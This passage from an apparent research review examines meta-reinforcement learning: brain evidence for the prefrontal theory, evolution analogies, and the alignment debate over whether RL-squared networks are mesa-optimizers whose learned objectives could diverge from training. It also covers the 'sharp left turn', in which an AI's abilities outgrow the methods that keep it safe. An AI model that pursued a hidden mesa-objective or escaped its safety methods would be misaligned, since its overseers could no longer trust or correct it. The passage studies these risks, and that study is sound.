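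The simulated version replaced the objects with photographs on a virtual screen. The network received raw pixels as input and had to turn its gaze first to a central cross and then to one of the pictures. Choosing the right picture gave a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong one gave −1. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs for training and a separate 1,000 for testing. The successful networks performed at chance on the first trial and almost perfectly after that, even with photographs that were not in the training set. They did equally well after training on a variant in which the wrong picture was new on every trial.

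Only 14 of the 50 networks reached maximal performance, however, and the published learning curves average those 14 alone. The networks also had to learn to process images and keep facing the screen, and many went a long time without reward before they could do either, whereas Harlow's monkeys could already see and reach when the experiment began. But even after the successful networks began to perform above chance, they needed a median of 4,875 task periods to reach their best performance, while the published monkey data cover 312 pairs of objects. The simulation shows that training by reward can produce one-trial learning of this kind, but it offers little support for the idea that such training does so reliably or as quickly as it happens in a monkey.

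### Rival explanations

All of these results were known before the simulations, and each has other explanations. Some researchers attribute changing learning rates to special-purpose mechanisms that detect surprise. Others explain the dopamine signals by supposing that the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus represents the hidden state of the task, such as which target currently yields reward, and passes this to the dopamine system. The meta-RL theory is attractive because it explains all of the results with one mechanism.

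The model does not always contradict rival accounts. In the third simulation, the network's activity formed separate clusters depending on which target was currently rewarded, so training had produced the kind of hidden-state representation that the rival account assumes. The two accounts can therefore describe what a trained brain does in the same way but differ on how it came to do it. Recordings from trained animals cannot easily distinguish them, so experimenters need to interfere with the training.

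The 2018 paper predicted that disrupting dopamine bursts during initial training would hinder the development of model-based behaviour, and that inactivating the prefrontal cortex would remove knowledge of the task's structure from dopamine signals. The theory also implies that an animal should need synaptic change in its prefrontal cortex while it is learning how to learn, but not when it later uses what it has learned.

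### Blocking synaptic change in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested this last implication in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Thirsty mice chose between two water spouts. On each trial, the apparatus filled one spout with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, or used probabilities of 0.525 and 0.175. The better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Within a session, the mice adjusted their preference from trial to trial, and over many sessions they got better at adjusting.

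To interfere with the slow improvement, Hattori and colleagues put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of five mice. Under blue light, the protein inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that neurons use to strengthen synapses. This inhibition prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. Five littermates received only a fluorescent marker. For 30 sessions, the researchers shone light into the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice.

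During the first five sessions, the two groups performed similarly. After that, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less often than the controls, and recent rewards influenced their choices less. They still took part in the task normally, and separate recordings showed no change in the neurons' firing rates. The inhibitor slowed their learning but did not stop it.

A different group of five mice first learned the task without any blocking. Once their behaviour was stable, Hattori and colleagues alternated sessions with and without the inhibitor, ten of each. They detected no change in performance or in the influence of past rewards. But trained mice still needed activity in this region. When the experimenters silenced the region on about 13 percent of trials in another group, past rewards lost most of their influence on the next choice, and the mice fell back on a preference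 for one side that was unrelated to recent rewards. The influence of reward largely returned on the following trials.

These findings fit the theory well. Strengthening synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex contributed to the slow learning. The fast learning depended on activity there but continued without that strengthening. The evidence that it continued is weaker, because a small effect could go undetected in five animals. The inhibitor also leaves some kinds of synaptic change intact, including brief changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. Since the blocking was local, changes in synapses elsewhere in the brain could still have supported learning from trial to trial.

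The experiment also fits the third premise only loosely. The mice had practiced three simpler tasks beforehand, but the 30 sessions used a single task whose better side kept changing. These sessions count as a stream of related tasks only if each change of side is treated as a new task.

Hattori and colleagues compared the mice with five recurrent networks trained on the same task. The networks used plain units without the LSTM's built-in memory controls. Their weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session, because updates after every trial would have let them learn from trial to trial through their weights instead of their activity. The researchers therefore built the separation between fast and slow learning into the networks, but had to find it by experiment in the mice. Training strengthened information about value in the networks' activity and made its form more stable across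 sessions. Imaging of the mice's orbitofrontal neurons showed similar changes, except that the signal for the difference in value between left and right grew stronger only in the networks.

### A regularity the mice missed

The mice and the networks learned different strategies. Water stayed in a spout until the mouse licked it, so the longer a spout went unchosen, the more likely it was to give a reward, as in the monkeys' task. With the closer pair of probabilities, a mouse that has chosen the richer spout three times in a row should try the other, which now holds water with probability 0.54, compared with 0.525 for the richer spout. The networks learned to exploit this and tended to switch sides whether or not their last choice had been rewarded. The mice showed no such tendency, even though they had recently spent about two weeks on a practice task that rewarded only alternation.

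Hattori and colleagues suggest that the objective behind the mice's learning may be closer to picking the side with the higher filling probability than to getting the most water. If so, the slow process in the mice was increasing a proxy for reward. Alternatively, the mice may have failed to track how long they had neglected a spout, or needed more training to notice that this mattered. All three explanations would lead to the same choices in this task, so the result does not show that the mice had a different goal from the networks.

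### Recordings from rats and monkeys

The mouse experiment shows that synaptic change matters for slow learning, but it provides less evidence about how the activity that carries out fast learning is reorganized. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed that activity in four rats. They excluded a fifth from the analysis because its training had differed and their model of behaviour fitted it poorly.

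The rats ran through a maze with three patches, each with two ports that sometimes delivered food. For the first week or two, they could do well just by learning from experience which ports delivered food. Sun and colleagues then made the chance of reward at a patch's ports fall with each return while the rat stayed in that patch, so a reward was now partly a sign that the patch was running out. The chance recovered only when the rat moved to another patch.

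On the first day with the rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until it stopped giving rewards. By days five to seven, they often left the best patch early, made a short visit to a poorer one and came back, even when they had just received a reward at the poorer one. To measure this change, Sun and colleagues fitted a model of choice with a depletion factor, where 1 means the rat behaves as if there were no depletion. The factor started near 1 and fell to about the true value of 0.8.

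Meanwhile, Sun and colleagues recorded from between 70 and 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. On average, single neurons carried information about value as strongly late in learning as early on, but the activity of the whole population came to develop differently over time. From this activity they decoded a "switch value", an estimate of how attractive it was to leave the current patch. Early in learning, the estimate fell after a reward and rose after a missed reward. Late in learning, it rose after both, as it should if the patch is running out. In three of the four rats, it also came to drop more sharply when the rat entered a new patch, before the rat could know whether the port would give a reward.

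The rats had acquired a new way of learning from reward, and the same outcome now moved their prefrontal activity in a different direction, which is the kind of change the theory calls for. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding in mice that some value signals became stronger with training, because the two studies recorded from different regions and the rats already knew the maze and its ports when the new rule began. Sun and colleagues did not examine synapses or interfere with the activity they recorded, so it is unclear whether synaptic change in this region produced the new dynamics, and whether the dynamics caused the new behaviour.

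Similar activity in a brain and an artificial network also doesn't show that the two were trained in the same way. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) compared recordings from two monkeys with 40 networks. One option gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and these probabilities swapped once partway through each block of trials. The networks were trained to imitate the choices of a Bayesian model, not to earn rewards. That model calculates the probability of a swap from the results so far, and had described the monkeys' behaviour in earlier work.

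Even so, the networks' activity resembled the monkeys' in several ways. Both contained a running estimate of the probability that the options had swapped, which rose after a missed reward and usually fell after a reward. Kim and colleagues point out that a network trained by reinforcement learning had shown a similar gradual shift in activity from trial to trial, and suggest that any network that learns such a task may show it, whatever the training method. If they are right, finding this pattern in the prefrontal cortex is not evidence that dopamine produced it.

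In the monkey recordings, the activity that carried the estimate stayed constant at the start of a trial, as one would expect of a stored number. It began to change when the choice appeared, but trials with different estimates followed separate paths, so the estimate was preserved. Some earlier networks could not have shown this because each of their trials lasted only one or a few time steps. When Kim and colleagues pushed their own networks' activity up or down along the direction that carried the estimate, the networks switched options earlier or later. They did not try this in the monkeys.

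### What the model leaves out

Most of the 2018 simulations treat the whole prefrontal system as one fully connected network, but real prefrontal cortex has distinct regions. The volatility signal in people came from the cingulate cortex, while other studies link model-based choice to the dorsolateral region and hidden task states to the orbitofrontal region. Later studies examined the orbitofrontal cortex in mice and recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex in rats and the dorsolateral region in monkeys. So far, the case for the theory combines findings from different regions and species, and only the mouse study interfered with synaptic change.

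Wang and colleagues suggest why this kind of learning might arise in some brain circuits and not in others. A circuit must receive information about recent actions and rewards, and its activity must last long enough to connect one trial with the next. They think the loop through the dorsal prefrontal cortex may meet both conditions, while others, such as the loop that controls movement, may not. They did not build a model with several loops to test this.

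A deeper difficulty concerns the outer loop. In the simulations, the part of the weight update that changes the network's choices has the form

Δw ∝ δ × ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂w

The first factor, δ, is the prediction error. The theory assigns it to dopamine, which could plausibly broadcast it across the brain as a single number. The second factor differs for every weight and measures how much a small change in that weight would have altered the probability of the action. The simulations calculate it by backpropagation through 100 to 300 time steps of the network's activity, but the theory doesn't explain how a synapse would obtain it. Hattori and colleagues, who also trained their networks by backpropagation, call the method nonbiological and allow that the mouse cortex may learn by a different rule. The simulations thus show what a recurrent network can become when its connections are adjusted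 with the precision of backpropagation. It remains to be shown that dopamine can train one as well with the information available at a synapse.

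## Which levels of nature the model represents

In the prefrontal theory, both loops run within one animal's life, but the argument from evolution requires an outer loop that runs over many generations. RL-squared has only two levels, so anyone who uses it as a model of nature has to choose which two processes it represents. A failure of the trained network is evidence about genes and fitness only if the outer loop represents evolution.

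### Three timescales

Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes three nested scales of learning. Evolution, the slowest, supplies what helps in nearly every environment, such as basic movements and expectations about how objects behave. Learning over a lifetime picks up the structure that tasks share, such as how to get around a city. Adaptation within a task is the fastest, as when a visitor looks for one restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each process gives the faster ones a head start. For example, animals have an innate tendency to form place cells, neurons that each fire in a particular location, but each animal has to learn its own map of each environment.

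Learning can also steer evolution. If animals that quickly learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, selection favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn, and parts of the behaviour can eventually become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a 1987 simulation, which *Learning and evolution* (2023) recounts. Some genes had fixed values and others stayed open, and learning filled the open ones at random. Evolution combined with this crude learning solved a problem that neither could solve alone.

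Evolution stores what it gains in the genome, lifetime learning mostly in synapses, and adaptation within a task in neural activity. The prefrontal theory covers only the last two. Its model represents evolution only through what the researchers fix in advance, such as the network's design and learning rule.

The evolutionary reading treats natural selection as the outer loop and everything an animal learns during its life as the inner loop. RL-squared fits this reading awkwardly, because changes in its network's activity have to represent years of synaptic change. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, by Thomas Miconi, divides most meta-learning methods into two families. In one, which includes RL-squared, the inner loop changes a network's activity, and the natural biological counterpart is the prefrontal theory. In the other, the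 inner loop changes the connections themselves, which is closer to what happens over an animal's life.

### A simulation with all three processes

Miconi built a model with a separate mechanism for each process. A network of 70 neurons received two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and had to answer 0 or 1. Sixteen rules can connect the pair of signals to the correct answer. Within a trial, the network had to keep the first signal in its activity. Over a lifetime of 400 trials with the same rule, it had to learn the rule by changing its connections. Evolution ran for 1,000 generations of 500 networks each. Miconi kept one rule ("are the two signals the same?") and its opposite out of evolution, and used the first as a test.

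Each connection had an effective strength of

w + c × p

The network inherited w, the connection's strength at birth, and c, which determined how much experience could change that strength. The learned part, p, started at zero in every life. To drive learning, the simulation gave the neurons small random jolts, and after each trial it changed p according to which jolts had preceded large or small errors. Evolution adjusted w and c to reduce the average error over the last 100 trials of a life.

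Networks from the first generation learned very little. After 1,000 generations, a network could learn the same-or-different rule, which none of its ancestors had encountered, within one life. So evolution had improved the networks' ability to learn new rules, not just stored the 14 rules used in training.

Miconi then removed changes in the connections, which left only two levels, as in RL-squared. The networks learned neither the training rules nor an easier test rule, even with twice as many neurons. Allowing changes only in the connections among ten of the neurons restored learning, though less reliably, so the gain did not come simply from a large increase in memory. Miconi also replaced evolution with one very long life that covered 1,000 tasks, and that network performed at chance on the test rule.

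Neither comparison shows how many levels a learner needs. The long life contained only 400,000 trials, while evolution drew on 200 million trials across 500,000 lives. Miconi attributes the two-level version's failure to the experiment requiring three levels. With only two, the network's activity alone had to handle the signals within each trial and discover the rule across trials, which he considers beyond such simple networks. But AdA, which is vastly larger, works out hidden rules over several attempts with only two levels.

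Even three levels leave out learning across tasks within a lifetime. Miconi counts a loop as a learning loop only if each pass through it acquires something new and unpredictable, stores it, and uses it before the pass ends. A single pull in a bandit doesn't qualify, because its result is useful only on later pulls, but an animal's life as a whole does, because the animal carries knowledge from one task to the next. Miconi's networks each faced only one task, so they had nothing to carry over. RL-squared networks also carry nothing over when the experimenter resets their activations after every task period. On the evolutionary reading, the in-context learner corresponds to an animal that faces only one problem in its life.

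### Two ways to compare AI with biology

People who use biology to forecast AI face the same choice of levels. In one mapping, evolution corresponds to the training of a model's weights, and lifetime learning to what the trained model learns in context. The argument from evolution uses this mapping, as does anyone who treats RL-squared as a small model of it.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes a different mapping, which he calls "genome = code". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human abilities.) The genome corresponds to the program that engineers write to train a system, so the engineers take evolution's role as designer. Lifetime learning corresponds to training the weights, and an adult's thought and action correspond to running the trained system.

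| Process in nature | Prefrontal theory | Evolution as weight training | Genome as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution over generations | Outside the model | Training the weights | Engineers designing the training program |
| Synaptic learning over a life | Training the weights | Learning in context | Training the weights |
| Adaptation within a task | Learning in context | Learning in context | The trained system at work |

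Human indifference to fitness is a precedent for what training might produce if training resembles evolution. If training is more like a lifetime of learning, a better precedent is how a person's experiences and innate rewards shape what they come to want.

### Byrnes's case against the evolutionary mapping

Byrnes argues against the forecast that engineers will build AGI by using an automated outer search to find an inner algorithm. In this forecast, the search does most of the design, so programmers can't explain how the result works, and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further changes from the outer search. RL-squared has all three features on a small scale.

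Byrnes begins with the historical record. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and then designed wings, without imitating natural selection. People also designed the well-known learning algorithms by hand. Byrnes thinks this division of labour makes sense because automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, while learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and work by fairly simple principles.

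He next argues that the inner loop could take too long. A learner that starts with no knowledge might need weeks or months to build a common-sense picture of the world. If each result took that long, the outer search could tune a few settings but could hardly design an algorithm. A learner that starts with knowledge avoids this delay, but training can then reward stored knowledge instead of the ability to learn. For example, if the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions, the learner does better if it already knows biology. Developers would also have to solve the same problem twice, once in the algorithm that changes the weights and again in the one that changes the activations.

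Finally, Byrnes expects a learned algorithm to run slowly. A network that mostly multiplies matrices can imitate a method such as tree search, which explores sequences of possible moves, but he thinks doing so might take orders of magnitude more computation than running a program written specifically for that method.

RL-squared is a partial answer to the argument about textbooks. Stored knowledge can't identify the good arm of a new bandit, so the network has to learn which one it is. But the network only has to learn what varies between tasks, because training can still put everything else into the weights. A developer who wanted an open-ended learner would need tasks that kept requiring new kinds of knowledge.

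One commenter objected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could read an article and then answer questions about it, an ability nobody had designed by hand. Byrnes accepted that this was learning of a sort, but doubted that activations could support a growing body of knowledge in which new ideas build on earlier ones. He noted that learning linear algebra changes a person's synapses. The commenter replied that an external memory or a very large running state might serve the same purpose. They disagreed about whether a system as capable as a person could work well without changing its own weights after training.

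Another commenter pointed to automated searches that had rediscovered known reinforcement-learning methods. Byrnes answered that the designers of one such search had deliberately included those methods among the candidates. A third commenter thought the analogy did not need a strict separation of levels, because training shapes the large-scale structure of a network much as evolution shaped the regions of the brain. One reply disputed Byrnes's estimate of the slowdown, putting it at well under a factor of ten.

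Byrnes described meta-learning research as mostly the tuning of algorithms that people had designed. RL-squared was an exception in 2016, since no programmer specifies how its activations should change with experience, and AdA is a much stronger one. Both show that an outer loop can design a learning algorithm, though neither shows that it could produce a learner with human breadth. Byrnes's objection therefore bears on how engineers are likely to build AI, but it doesn't count against using RL-squared to study evolution, where an outer process certainly designed the learner.

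### Pope's argument from restarted learners

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite how quickly human civilization overtook genetic change. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) objects that this leap in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

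Pope attributes that speed to culture, arguing that human abilities took off when people could keep some of what earlier generations had learned. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small changes in gene frequencies remain. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

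AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and do not usually discard their learners after each small step of an outer process. To reproduce the human leap, Pope argues, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He notes that one well-known meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and that later researchers got similar results after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

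A commenter later suggested that long chains of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, come close to meeting Pope's conditions. Another replied that training can adjust the weights in response to what the model wrote, whereas evolution cannot copy an animal's observations into its genome. The model also starts each chain with knowledge from earlier training, including some representation of human values. This reply is strongest when developers train on the contents of the reasoning. If they reward only the final answer, the outer process gets direct feedback on the result but not on the steps.

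Pope also disputes the usual description of the human case, in which selection trained people in the ancestral environment and they were then deployed in a modern one. The brain of a person born today learns in the modern environment, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of a similar system. A difference in their behaviour is not an example of one trained system meeting unfamiliar inputs.

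This is a good objection to comparing humans with an ordinary model whose behaviour is fixed before it meets new inputs. But RL-squared has the structure Pope describes. Its weights correspond to the genome, and each task period begins with fresh activations and new learning. Testing the network on an unfamiliar task is like raising a child with ancestral genes in a modern city. Pope's argument is therefore a reason to prefer RL-squared to ordinary training as a model of the human case, but also a reason to doubt how much the human case reveals about AI.

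### Where weight training differs from selection

Even if the outer loop stands for evolution, it is usually trained in a way that assigns credit differently from natural selection. RL-squared's outer loop raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the reward that followed, so a bandit with 100 pulls provides 100 separate signals. Natural selection acts on how many descendants an animal leaves over its whole life, so it cannot separate one excellent decision from the many poor ones the same animal made.

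An evolution strategy narrows this gap. Miconi's version made many copies of the current network, gave each copy a random change, and scored it once at the end of its life. The next generation moved in the direction

F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N

where εᵢ is the random change given to copy i and Fᵢ is its score. Changes that went with high scores therefore have more influence. In each generation, 500 scores had to guide the adjustment of 9,800 inherited numbers, two for each of the 4,900 possible connections.

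This difference in credit probably matters less than it seems. With small random changes and enough copies, an evolution strategy moves the weights in roughly the same average direction as a method that credits single actions, because both estimate how total reward depends on the weights. Coarse feedback makes the outer loop noisier and slower, so the evolution strategy needs much more experience, but it doesn't by itself change the outer loop's objective.

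The length of the inner loop is another difference. The bandit experiments of 2016 used at most 500 pulls per task period. Miconi's simulated lifetimes lasted 20,000 time steps, too many for backpropagation to be practical, so he used an evolution strategy. That is still far fewer than Pope's estimate of more than a billion brain updates in 20 years. A longer inner loop gives experience more time to shape the learner, so the short task periods of RL-squared could understate how far a learner produced by selection can move from its starting point.

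The outer loop can also store far more information than the inner one. A 48-unit network of the kind used in the prefrontal simulations has more than 9,000 recurrent weights but only 96 numbers in its running state. The reverse is true in humans. Byrnes compares a genome of less than a gigabyte with more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex, though he cautions that synapse count doesn't directly measure stored information. Humans therefore have to learn most of what they know from experience, while the weights of RL-squared can hold detailed answers in advance.

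Léger and colleagues narrow this gap with three evolved settings, which control how strongly the network feeds back on itself, how strongly it responds to inputs, and how long it retains them. They tested agents with these settings on three control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, and hid all information about speed. An ordinary agent without memory could not solve the problems, but the agents with evolved settings scored nearly as well as an agent that could see the speeds. A very small genome can therefore help a learner considerably without specifying each connection.

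Even with these changes, both loops use the same reward. In RL-squared, the network receives the same rewards that the outer loop adds up. Miconi's networks learned from their error on each trial, and evolution selected them by the average of that error. The agents of Léger and colleagues also learned from the reward that determined their fitness. Animals, by contrast, learn from pleasure, pain and other signals that selection produced, and these signals do not always match reproductive success. Miconi suggests letting a network generate its own learning signal, which would let evolution shape what the network learns from as reward, but he did not try this.

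All of these models omit several features of biology. An evolution strategy averages over changed copies of one network, whereas real populations contain competing lineages that exchange genes. An experimenter sets the score, which does not depend on what rivals do. The models also omit growth, although *Born to Learn* (2017) treats development as a process separate from evolution and learning.

### When the outer loop builds a fixed behaviour

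The outer loop doesn't always produce an agent that learns. Biologists usually expect innate behaviour where conditions stay the same across generations and learning where they vary. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) show in *Learning Not to Learn* that learning also requires enough time for the agent to benefit from what it discovers.

In the experiment, RL-squared networks trained on a two-armed bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ, drawn for each life from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ. A large σₚ means that μ differs greatly between lives, and a large σₗ means that a network needs many pulls to learn which arm is better.

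Suppose a player spends n of its T pulls trying the uncertain arm and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

−n + (T − n) × E[max(m, 0)]

where m is its estimate of μ after the trial pulls. Each trial pull costs one unit on average, and the rest of the life has to pay that back. If payouts have no noise, one pull reveals μ exactly. With σₚ = 2, that pull is worthwhile in any life of at least 4 pulls. With σₚ = 1 the life must last at least 14 pulls, and with σₚ = 0.5 at least 237.

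Noise can make learning not worthwhile even when lives differ. With σₚ = 1, the uncertain arm is the better one in about one life in six. In a life of 100 pulls without noise, exploring gains about 7 units on average. With noise of σₗ = 3, no fixed number of trial pulls increases the average reward, so the best policy is to ignore the uncertain arm, even though it would have been better in some lives.

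The networks, each with 48 LSTM units and trained on 30,000 bandits, followed this pattern. Where exploration was the better strategy in theory, they tried the uncertain arm and used the results. Where it was not, they always chose the arm that gave a reward of 0, even in tests where the other arm was better. With longer lifetimes, the outer loop produced a learner under a wider range of conditions.

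Near the boundary between the two outcomes, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Learning was only slightly better than not learning there. Some networks learned to explore, while others never tried the uncertain arm. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. The same outer objective and task distribution can therefore produce a learner or a fixed habit, depending on where training starts.

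A second experiment used a 6 × 6 maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium reward could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11, and both stayed there for the whole life. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to the start and could collect it again. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest searched for the large one. Some switched to the small reward near the end of a life, when they no longer had time to reach a better one. Agents did worse when tested on lives much shorter or longer than those they had trained for.

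Real animals also have reason to rely on fixed behaviour because some mistakes are fatal. A bad pull in these bandits loses only a little reward, but *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* notes that people who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived. Feedback can also come too late to be useful. An animal cannot find out how many descendants each habit produces in time to choose among them, so Lange and Sprekeler's reasoning suggests that animals would evolve innate likings for things such as food and sex, and learn how to get them.

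## Whether the fast learner has an objective at all

Selection gave people a taste for sugar, and people now make plans to satisfy it. RL-squared can model that only if the trained network also has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues set a demanding standard for this. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between outputs.

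The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so good results don't show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. Its designer searched through possible shapes until one worked. An observer can always attribute a goal to a system from its behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective. Formally, it is the reward function that a perfect method for inferring rewards from choices would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it may only restate how the cap behaves, in which case it predicts nothing new.

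If a network has a mesa-objective, it also uses that objective to choose its actions in unfamiliar environments, so its behaviour there should keep serving it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* focuses on internal search for this reason. It assumes that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though it concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Discussions of RL-squared often run together three claims about a network with frozen weights: that its results improve with experience, that it runs a learning algorithm, and that it searches for actions that serve an objective it represents. The two-armed bandit with payout probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 shows how far apart they are. The best player there needs only k, the running count of evidence for the left arm. One network could implement this player as a bare counter, plus a rule to pull left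 when the count is positive and right when it is negative. Another network could turn k into the probability that the left arm is good,

P = 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ)

then work out the expected payout of each arm, 0.25 + 0.5P for the left and 0.75 − 0.5P for the right, and pull the arm with the larger one.

Apart from ties, these two networks would make the same choices in every game. Both improve with experience, so it is reasonable to say that both learn. But the counter never represents how much reward an action would bring, while the other network scores its options by expected reward and picks the best. That network would narrowly meet the definition of an optimizer, because its search covers only two options and looks one pull ahead.

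### The dispute over emergent learning algorithms

Matthew Botvinick, one of the neuroscientists behind the prefrontal theory, said in an interview that in the DeepMind work, one learning algorithm gave rise to another that nobody had set out to build. He said this happens whenever a system with memory is trained by reward on a series of related tasks. In 2020 Adam Scholl, a contributor to an online AI safety forum, wrote up the interview with some alarm. He considered the work a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimizers even when nobody intends it.

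Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement-learning theory. In a new bandit the agent doesn't know which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on the results so far. Shah found this no stranger than a network that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is. He was happy to call the result a learned learning algorithm, but he objected to readers changing their views about mesa-optimization because of it. He argued that if a mesa-optimizer has to search, a bandit experiment is close to zero evidence for one, because a network can store good behaviour without searching.

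Scholl had two main answers. He pointed to the network's model-based choices in the two-step task, which sounded to him like a description of search. He also argued that if the prefrontal cortex searches, and if a process like RL-squared trained it, then larger systems trained the same way may also come to search.

The two-step result can't show that the fast learner has an objective, because a stored rule could produce the same choices. The argument from the brain is better, but it depends on the prefrontal theory's account of how the cortex acquires its abilities, and the evidence for that account is still incomplete. Hubinger agreed with Shah on the main point, saying that the experiments were not evidence about the internal structure of models. He and his co-authors had described this line of work as the closest that existing research came to producing mesa-optimizers, which is consistent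 with his agreement because the closest work could still have fallen short of producing one.

Shah's reply does understate what the experiments contributed. Theory describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, training fell well short of that policy, and on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks it mostly failed. The 2016 and 2018 papers showed that an ordinary outer loop can find a good learner in some settings. That finding is useful, but it concerns learning and doesn't address search.

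The participants also disagreed about how broadly to define "search". Scholl leaned toward a broad definition and found it hard to see how a network could reliably find its way out of a maze without searching for the exit. Shah answered that such a broad definition makes any generally intelligent policy a mesa-optimizer, so no experiment could make that conclusion more or less likely.

### Search and control

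Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, addressed the dispute by dividing mesa-optimizers into two types. A mesa-searcher compares several possible actions or plans and chooses one. A mesa-controller steers toward some outcome without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. The counting network in the bandit example is a controller, and the network that compares expected payouts is a very small searcher.

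Controllers seem less worrying, because a thermostat can't devise a new plan when someone blocks the old one. But Demski worried that a learned reinforcement-learning algorithm might adapt to new situations and arrive at behaviour that training had never rewarded, even without searching through a model of the world.

He doubted, however, that the experiments had shown a learning algorithm in any strong sense. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a system can predict a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call this learning. If the length of rainy spells varies, and the pattern itself also drifts over the months, the system has to adjust to more and more of what it has recently seen, until its predictions look like those of a general learning method. At some point, acquiring a general way of adapting may become easier than storing each regularity separately. Demski said he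 had no idea whether the networks in the published experiments had reached that point or had only learned a good model of their tasks. Shah thought there was no sharp boundary between the two.

Demski first called the experiments significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, then revised this to a small amount of evidence. The reasoning that the dispute prompted still left him more worried than before.

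A later essay on the same forum argues that almost every reinforcement-learning agent does learned optimization. Most tasks are collections of tasks, since mazes, opponents and starting positions vary, and an agent that has memory and can tell what led to reward will learn to adapt to the one it faces. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a more formal reason to expect this, at least for prediction. If a predictor has finitely many memory states and reads an endless stream of data, it must return to some memory state repeatedly. Each stretch between two returns works like a separate task that starts from the same memory, so continued training on the stream amounts to training over many tasks. They warn that in this situation engineers can't easily control what the system learns to learn.

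"Learned optimization" in the essay means learned reinforcement learning, which is weaker than what Hubinger and colleagues define. Its author suggests that a network might handle uncertainty with something like planning. It would pick out a few likely states of the world, work out the best action in each, and weight the answers by how likely each state is. But he adds that a network might instead learn shortcuts that produce the weighted answer in one step.

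### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

The theory that Shah appealed to can be made exact. Ortega and colleagues begin with prediction, where the mathematics is simplest. The experimenter draws a task θ with probability P(θ), and the network sees only the observations x₁, x₂, … that this task generates. Among all the training sequences that begin in a given way, the next observation occurs with probability

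P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | θ, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

A network with the lowest possible prediction error must make the same predictions as a Bayesian, whatever happens inside it. A Bayesian averages the predictions for each possible task, weighted by the probability of that task given the evidence. The training program does not calculate these weights. They arise because tasks that rarely produce a certain opening are rare among the sequences that begin with it.

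Take coins whose chance of landing heads is anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. After h heads in n flips, the best prediction for another head is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

so two heads and a tail give 3/5. A network could produce 0.6 by updating a distribution over possible coins, by counting heads, or by interpolating from similar sequences it met in training.

The result extends to action, with reward in place of prediction error. The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and then acts as well as its evidence allows until the task period ends. An agent that earns the highest possible average reward always takes an action with the highest value. A fully trained RL-squared network therefore acts as if it held beliefs about its task, updated them by Bayes' rule and maximized expected reward. The theorem doesn't show that the network actually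 does these things, because it covers only the network's choices and would hold equally for a network that looked up its actions in an enormous table.

Ortega and colleagues describe another kind of trained agent that clearly shows the difference between beliefs and aims. It learns to match the actions of experts who know which task they are in. Since the agent doesn't know, the best it can do is choose each action with the probability that an expert would choose it, given the evidence so far, which is Thompson sampling. This agent also behaves as if it updated beliefs, but it doesn't maximize reward. In the bandit with the informative eleventh arm, Thompson sampling missed about half of the available reward as a result.

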